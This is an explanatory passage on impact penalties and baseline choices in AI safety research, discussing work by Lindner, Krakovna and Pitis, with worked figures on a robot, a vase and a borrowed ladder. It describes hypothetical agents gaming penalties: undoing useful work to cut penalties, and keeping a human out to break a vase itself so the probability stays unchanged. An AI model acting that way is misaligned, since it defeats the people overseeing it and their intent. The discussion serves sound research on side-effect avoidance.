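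The penalties also accumulate. Suppose a robot completes one useful job a week, and each leaves a lasting difference that carries a penalty of 1 a week. Over a year, the penalties come to 1,378, compared with 52 if the robot incurred each only once. The robot would save 51 by undoing its first job after a week. By contrast, an unreachability penalty stays at its maximum once the robot can't get back to the baseline, so it no longer discourages anything, as in the Sushi gridworld.

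The chosen starting point may also be a bad one. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent had done nothing after taking over, the car would have crashed, so getting the passengers home safely counts as an impact.

They also point out that in a chaotic environment any action, however small, eventually makes the world very different. An agent that walks across a room may change whether it rains on a given day next year. A penalty heavy enough to matter then stops the agent from doing anything, and a lighter one may fail to prevent real harm. One remedy they discuss is to compare probabilities instead of particular outcomes, because walking across the room hardly changes the chance of rain that day.

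This conflicts with what Krakovna and colleagues want in the room with the vase. An agent that kept the human out and broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. It would therefore incur no penalty, even though it had interfered with the human and caused a side effect.

One compromise is to restart the baseline from time to time. This is harmless between training episodes if the simulator resets the whole world, because no earlier effect survives. In a real house, only the baseline would restart. If it restarted every midnight, a robot that borrowed a ladder on Monday and meant to return it on Tuesday would keep it. A robot whose objective ended at midnight would return it on Monday evening, if it had time. Krakovna suggested restarting after each sub-task instead, but called this "ad hoc".

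There is a good argument for restarting the baseline eventually. Pitis warns that under perfect consistency, the preferences held at the first moment determine all later decisions, even if people's preferences have changed by then. For an impact penalty, this would mean judging a robot for ever against the state of the house on the day the robot arrived.

Pitis considers having the agent follow each plan for a set number of steps before making a new one. In the example of work and play, one day of play followed by 30 days of work is worth about 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, which is more than the 3.00 from working every day. The agent therefore loses little by giving up control of the distant future. But each new plan restores the original weights, so the agent takes another day off.

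Pitis prefers to let old preferences fade gradually, and a designer could treat a baseline the same way. Suppose the ladder's original place starts with the full weight in the penalty, and each day a tenth of its remaining weight shifts to the ladder's current place. After three days, the penalty for keeping the ladder is 2.19 and the total for returning it, including the effort, is 1.81, so the robot returns it. After four days the figures are 1.97 and 2.03, so the robot keeps it. If only a hundredth of the remaining weight shifted each day, the robot would still return the ladder after 40 days.
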